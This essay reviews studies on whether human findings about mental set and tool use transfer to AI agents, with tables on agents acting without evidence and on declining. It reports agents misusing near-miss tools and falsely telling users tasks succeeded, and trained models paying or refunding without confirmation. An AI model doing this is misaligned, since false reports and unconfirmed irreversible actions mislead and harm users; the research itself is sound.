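Passing the conditions test is also weak evidence about mechanism. In an early study of GPT-3, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) looked for five effects known from human psychology and found four, including a link between small numbers and "left" and between large numbers and "right". People respond faster to small numbers with the left hand, and one explanation is a mental number line. GPT-3 had no hands or reaction times, so the researchers had it answer with the words "left" and "right" and measured the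 probability it assigned to the correct answer. The model might have picked up the association from text without having anything like a number line.

GPT-3's results didn't always match the human ones in detail either. People find it easier to compare two things that are further apart, and GPT-3 was likewise more confident when comparing animals or numbers that differed more in size. But the effect was absent for letters of the alphabet and reversed for months. Another study had tested GPT-3 for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, but Shaki and colleagues failed to find it. They left open whether the model had imitated the human effects or developed them independently.

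### Why might human findings transfer?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including descriptions of habits, shortcuts and mistakes. A model that predicts such text well could reproduce some of the behaviour behind it. An agent's context can also act like the recent practice that produces what *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* calls a short-term mental set. Its training can act like the expertise that produces a long-term one.

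Forgetting can lead a person to repeat a mistake, but it can't explain why some of Ye's agents went back to tools that had stopped working. The agents had the full text of up to 90 turns in their context, including every failure notice. A model may still give too little weight to text it has in context. The best evidence for how the set effect works in chess is that players' eyes keep returning to one corner of the board, which has no direct counterpart in an agent.

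A model can know a good deal about what objects can do without having a body. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) presents 20 new problems in which the usual tool is missing. In one, the task is to take a hot cake out of the oven without mittens, using a balloon, a saucepan lid, a beach towel or a chef's hat. The towel is the right answer, though the lid and the hat are more closely associated with kitchens. GPT-4o averaged 85% when prompted to evaluate each object separately, less than a point below the 100 human participants. Without that instruction, it scored about 12 points below them.

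Similar scores don't imply that models and people use similar methods. When Gjerde and colleagues asked the human participants how they had solved the problems, 65% said they had visualized them and 23% said they had reasoned about the objects' properties. A model could do well by reasoning about properties alone. Software agents may also know that a towel protects the hand, but they have nothing that corresponds to a hand getting ready to grasp the towel.

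Agents also differ from Luchins's students in how they were rewarded. The students formed their habit from a few successes in one sitting, whereas reinforcement learning may already have taught an agent to prefer acting to declining. A model has probably read about the puzzle too, while the students may have been new to it. If a model solves the extinction problem, it may be recalling a textbook's explanation of the set effect rather than showing that it isn't subject to the effect.

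### Do psychological tests measure the same thing in a model?

Researchers disagree about whether tests designed for people have construct validity when language models take them. *Measuring what Matters (2025)* defines construct validity as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed formal checks for this because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly.

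*AI Psychometrics* (2026) defends using such tests and proposes four checks. Answers to questions about the same trait should agree, and answers about different traits should be distinguishable. The answers should also predict related ones, and the relationships among traits should match those found in people. These checks are sensible, but a model trained on human text could pass all four by reproducing the correlations in people's answers, without sharing the mechanism that produces them.

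*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes the opposing view that researchers can't assume a human trait such as anxiety exists in a "disembodied" statistical model. It recommends that they first redefine the trait for models, then write new test items instead of copying the human ones. It also recommends giving a model several differently worded versions of the same problem. If the model does much better on some versions than others, it may be retrieving answers from its training data. The experiment proposed earlier follows this advice by replacing jars with calendar tools.

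For forced misuse, this objection applies more to the explanation than to the measurement. Researchers can observe whether an agent called `create_event` and told the user that the meeting had moved, and the user has two meetings whatever the cause. But calling the agent "rigid" implies a trait that should also appear in other tests. There is slight evidence of such a trait, since DeepSeek V4 Pro missed the newly working tools in Ye's test more often than GPT-5.5 and also failed more often to decline Liu and colleagues' tasks with a missing tool. However, two models are too few to establish a correlation, and GPT-5.5 also scores higher on a general capability index, which could explain both results.

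*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) adds the requirement of ecological validity, meaning that test results should hold in real settings. A model that passes a card sorting test could still keep calling a broken calendar tool, and its behavior with the tool matters more to anyone deploying it as an agent.

### What changes when agents get the human treatment?

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested directly for a mental set in models, with ambiguous results. It gave two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o worked examples before mathematics problems. The examples made the models more accurate but did not change the number of steps in their solutions, whereas Luchins's practice problems led people to use more steps than necessary. The paper still treats the models' need for several steps where a person needs one as a sign of a mental set. This inference seems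 weak, because a model may need to write out its working. Ye's agents, which often went back to a group of tools they had settled on, remain better evidence that the human finding carries over to agents.

The effects of warnings and time pressure are easier to compare between humans and agents. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on tasks where their tools did not return evidence the agents needed. The researchers then added either a general message of urgency or an explicit warning that supporting evidence was missing, and counted how often each agent acted anyway.

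| Agent | Acted without the evidence | Acted when the prompt was urgent | Acted after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| GLM | 20 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 20 of 43 |
| Qwen | 23 of 43 | 23 of 42 | 21 of 43 |

In the urgency comparison, Qwen acted on 23 of 42 tasks both with and without the urgent message. None of the six changes was clearly different from zero. The study gives no sign that urgency made agents act more rashly, though with so few tasks it could have missed a moderate effect. An urgent message also doesn't reduce a model's time to think the way a deadline does for a person. A closer equivalent would be a limit on how much the model can write while reasoning. The evidence on how such a limit would affect agents is mixed, since reasoning mostly helped agents stop in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* but was associated with more failures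 in Yin and colleagues' study.

It is more surprising that the warning failed, because Ye's instruction to switch tools and Liu and colleagues' clause against substituting tools each helped two models considerably. Those instructions told the agent what to do, whereas a warning that something is missing leaves it to work that out. Luchins's "Don't be blind" was vague in the same way.

*Inflexibility of experts* (2008) found that a familiar chess solution kept even experts from finding the best one. The effect of expertise is harder to test in agents because researchers rarely control what a model has learned. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) provide a partial parallel. They trained small open models on office tools, and the training included asking the user before any action that could not be undone.

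Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the models tools they had not seen before, from an online shop. Over 547 tasks, the original Qwen3-4B paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation seven times, compared with 24 and 37 times for two trained versions. They suspect that the trained models had linked asking for confirmation to particular tool names. When they varied the names and added each tool's effects to its description, the count fell only from 24 to 19, so names are at most part of the explanation. The result shows that practice with one set of tools can make an agent less careful with another, but not that it makes an agent use a familiar tool on an impossible task.

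### Verdicts on eight findings

In the table, "supported" means that an experiment changed the relevant condition for agents and produced a similar effect, even if the error was not forced misuse. None of the eight findings has passed the mechanism test.

| Finding in people | Verdict for agents | Reason | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice makes people keep using a method | Supported | Some agents returned to tools they had settled on after those tools stopped working | Practice with `create_event` does not increase its misuse when the right tool is missing |
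| Warnings help some people | Supported, for specific instructions | Instructions to switch tools or not to substitute them helped several models | The same instructions fail when an unsuitable tool reports success |
| Time pressure makes people more rigid | Unlikely | Urgent prompts did not increase unsupported actions | Misuse rises steadily as researchers reduce the amount of reasoning allowed |
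| Experts can miss better solutions because of familiar ones | Plausible but untested | Training changes which tools models prefer, but no study has isolated its effect on misuse | Copies of a model trained on different tools misuse different tools |
| People avoid familiar solutions that plainly fail | Plausible but untested | Some benchmark results fit, but none varies how nearly a tool fits while the right one is missing | Misuse is equally common with obviously failing and nearly adequate tools, or rises as tools become more adequate |
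| People see uses that an object lacks | Supported | A misleading input name steered models to an email tool without a field the user needed | Rewriting an unsuitable tool's text has no effect once the right tool is missing |
| Seeing an object prepares people to use it | Unlikely | The human effect is small and may concern only hand movements, and strong models mostly ignored useless mathematics tools | Strong agents call unrelated tools as often as `create_event` |
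| People overlook unusual uses of objects | Plausible but untested | GPT-4o could find unusual uses, but the study did not first show it the usual ones | Using `create_event` and `delete_event` separately makes agents less likely to combine them to move a meeting |

### Do agents avoid tools that plainly fail?

In Sheridan and Reingold's chess experiment, about half of the experts chose a familiar move when it was good but not the best, and none chose it when it was a blunder. If agents are similar, developers can expect them to reject clearly useless tools but misuse nearly adequate ones.

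However, an agent can avoid a bad tool either by never considering it or by noticing that it doesn't work. Let a be the probability that the agent considers a tool, and m the probability that it then never notices the misfit, before or after the call. If the agent always goes ahead when it doesn't notice, the chance of forced misuse is a × m. With invented numbers, a currency converter might have a = 0.1 and m = 0.05, which gives 0.5%. For `create_event`, a = 0.9 and m = 0.5 would give 45%. If `create_event` instead returned an error saying that it can't change existing events, m might fall to 0.1 and misuse to 9%, but a would stay at 0.9 because the agent sees the error only after the call.

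The chess result probably concerns m. Across all four positions, experts took an average of 0.4 seconds to first look at the corner with the familiar move, and club players took 0.7 seconds. The familiar move apparently attracted them almost at once, even though it was a blunder in three of the positions. They avoided the blunder by checking the move. The closest match for an agent is therefore a tempting tool that visibly fails, such as a calendar tool that returns an error. Most benchmarks instead test irrelevant tools, which an agent can avoid without checking anything.

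Liu and colleagues' results include a comparison closer to the chess positions. Among pairs whose original task a model had solved, the 17 models declined an average of 76% of the time when a tool they needed broke, but only 32% when records conflicted. A broken tool is a visible sign that something is wrong. When records conflict, every call can succeed, so the agent has to compare the results to notice the problem. This fits the idea that agents, like chess players, are more likely to go wrong when nothing visibly fails.

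But the two kinds of task differ in more than visibility. When records conflict, an agent may have a reason to trust one over another, and that is a different problem from having a tool that almost fits the task. Even when a tool visibly broke, DeepSeek V3.2 declined only 31% of the time.

Ye's test is evidence against the prediction. Three of the four models often missed the newly working group while calling tools that returned only failure notices. Retrying such a tool for a turn or two is reasonable because online services do recover, while a chess blunder remains a mistake. Retrying for 25 turns, as one DeepSeek agent did, is much harder to defend. GPT-5.5 usually included the working group, so avoiding plain failures may depend on the model. A minority of the club players also chose blunders, but a handful of chess positions and four models are too few to establish a common pattern.

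For tools that fail less visibly, the evidence is also mixed. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added irrelevant material to questions and found that models were less accurate and reasoned for longer when the material more closely resembled the question. Longer material did not lengthen the answers, which suggests that the models mistook similar text for useful information. However, the added material was documents and old conversations, not tools. In Choi and colleagues' mathematics problems, similar tools had no consistent effect on accuracy when the right tools were still on the list.

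*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* found that leading models called an irrelevant tool in about a fifth of cases, so they don't reject useless tools as reliably as the experts rejected blunders. The paper suggests that weak reasoning may make an irrelevant tool seem meaningful. Not every model is misled by a plausible but wrong tool, since Qwen3-4B hardly ever used one in Ke and colleagues' tests.

Training studies offer better evidence that near-miss tools pose a separate problem. In *ASTRA* (2026), agents trained with randomly chosen irrelevant tools on their lists did better than agents trained with only the right tools. A mixture ranging from near-miss to obviously unrelated tools worked best. Kovalenko and Redchych found a sharper difference when they added two kinds of declining to the training of Qwen3-4B.

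| Training | Declined when all tools were irrelevant | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 7 |
| Office tools | 75.0% | 24 |
| Office tools, with examples of declining when a tool was absent | 75.0% | 42 |
| Office tools, with examples of declining a near-miss tool | 89.6% | 64 |

The model learned to reject a tool that was present but irrelevant from near-miss examples, but not from examples in which the tool was absent. It seems to have learned to respond to a particular cue rather than to decline in general. After near-miss training, the model also more often bought and refunded items without asking first, and its success on tasks that required a refund for a delivered order fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that contrasting tools that fit with tools that don't improved the model's decisions about when to call a tool but made it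 less likely to ask first. These results do not show that untrained agents misuse near-miss tools more than unrelated ones, because the test measured only irrelevant tools.

Several confounds make the existing benchmarks hard to use for that comparison. One is that an agent may not need a tool at all. When Claude-4.6 called one of the wrong mathematics tools in Choi and colleagues' study, its final answer was correct 98.1% of the time, so these calls did little harm and may even have helped. Choi and colleagues also built a harder set of 329 problems, in which removing the right tools lowered accuracy much more. That set would be better for studying misuse, although an agent would still get no credit for declining.

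A nearly adequate tool is also more likely to be a legitimate substitute, as in a few of the Edinburgh tasks, and a benchmark that misses such cases will count sensible improvisation as misuse. This error would be largest for the closest tools, the same ones predicted to be misused more. Similar wording is also a poor measure of closeness. `append_row` could do the same thing as `create_event`, while `update_event` does something different despite its similar name.

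An agent that calls a plainly useless tool may still have noticed the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that agents continued to query sources they had judged useless, and they cite similar results from simple gambling tasks, where models state the right strategy and then don't follow it. Chess players who see that a move is a blunder have an obvious reason not to play it, but an agent whose training never penalized wrong calls may lack such a reason. In that case, better feedback from the tool would not be enough to stop it.

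Babu and Iyer's tool list already separates tools that are relevant but wrong, such as `create_event` for an update, from tools in unrelated areas such as finance. Researchers could remove the right tool, confirm that no substitute remains, and give agents the rest. They would count a call as misuse only if the agent then falsely reported success. If agents misused the relevant tools much more often than the unrelated ones, and misused them less when they returned an error, that would support the prediction. If the error did not reduce misuse, the similarity to chess would be superficial, because agents would be avoiding tools that look irrelevant without checking the ones that look right.
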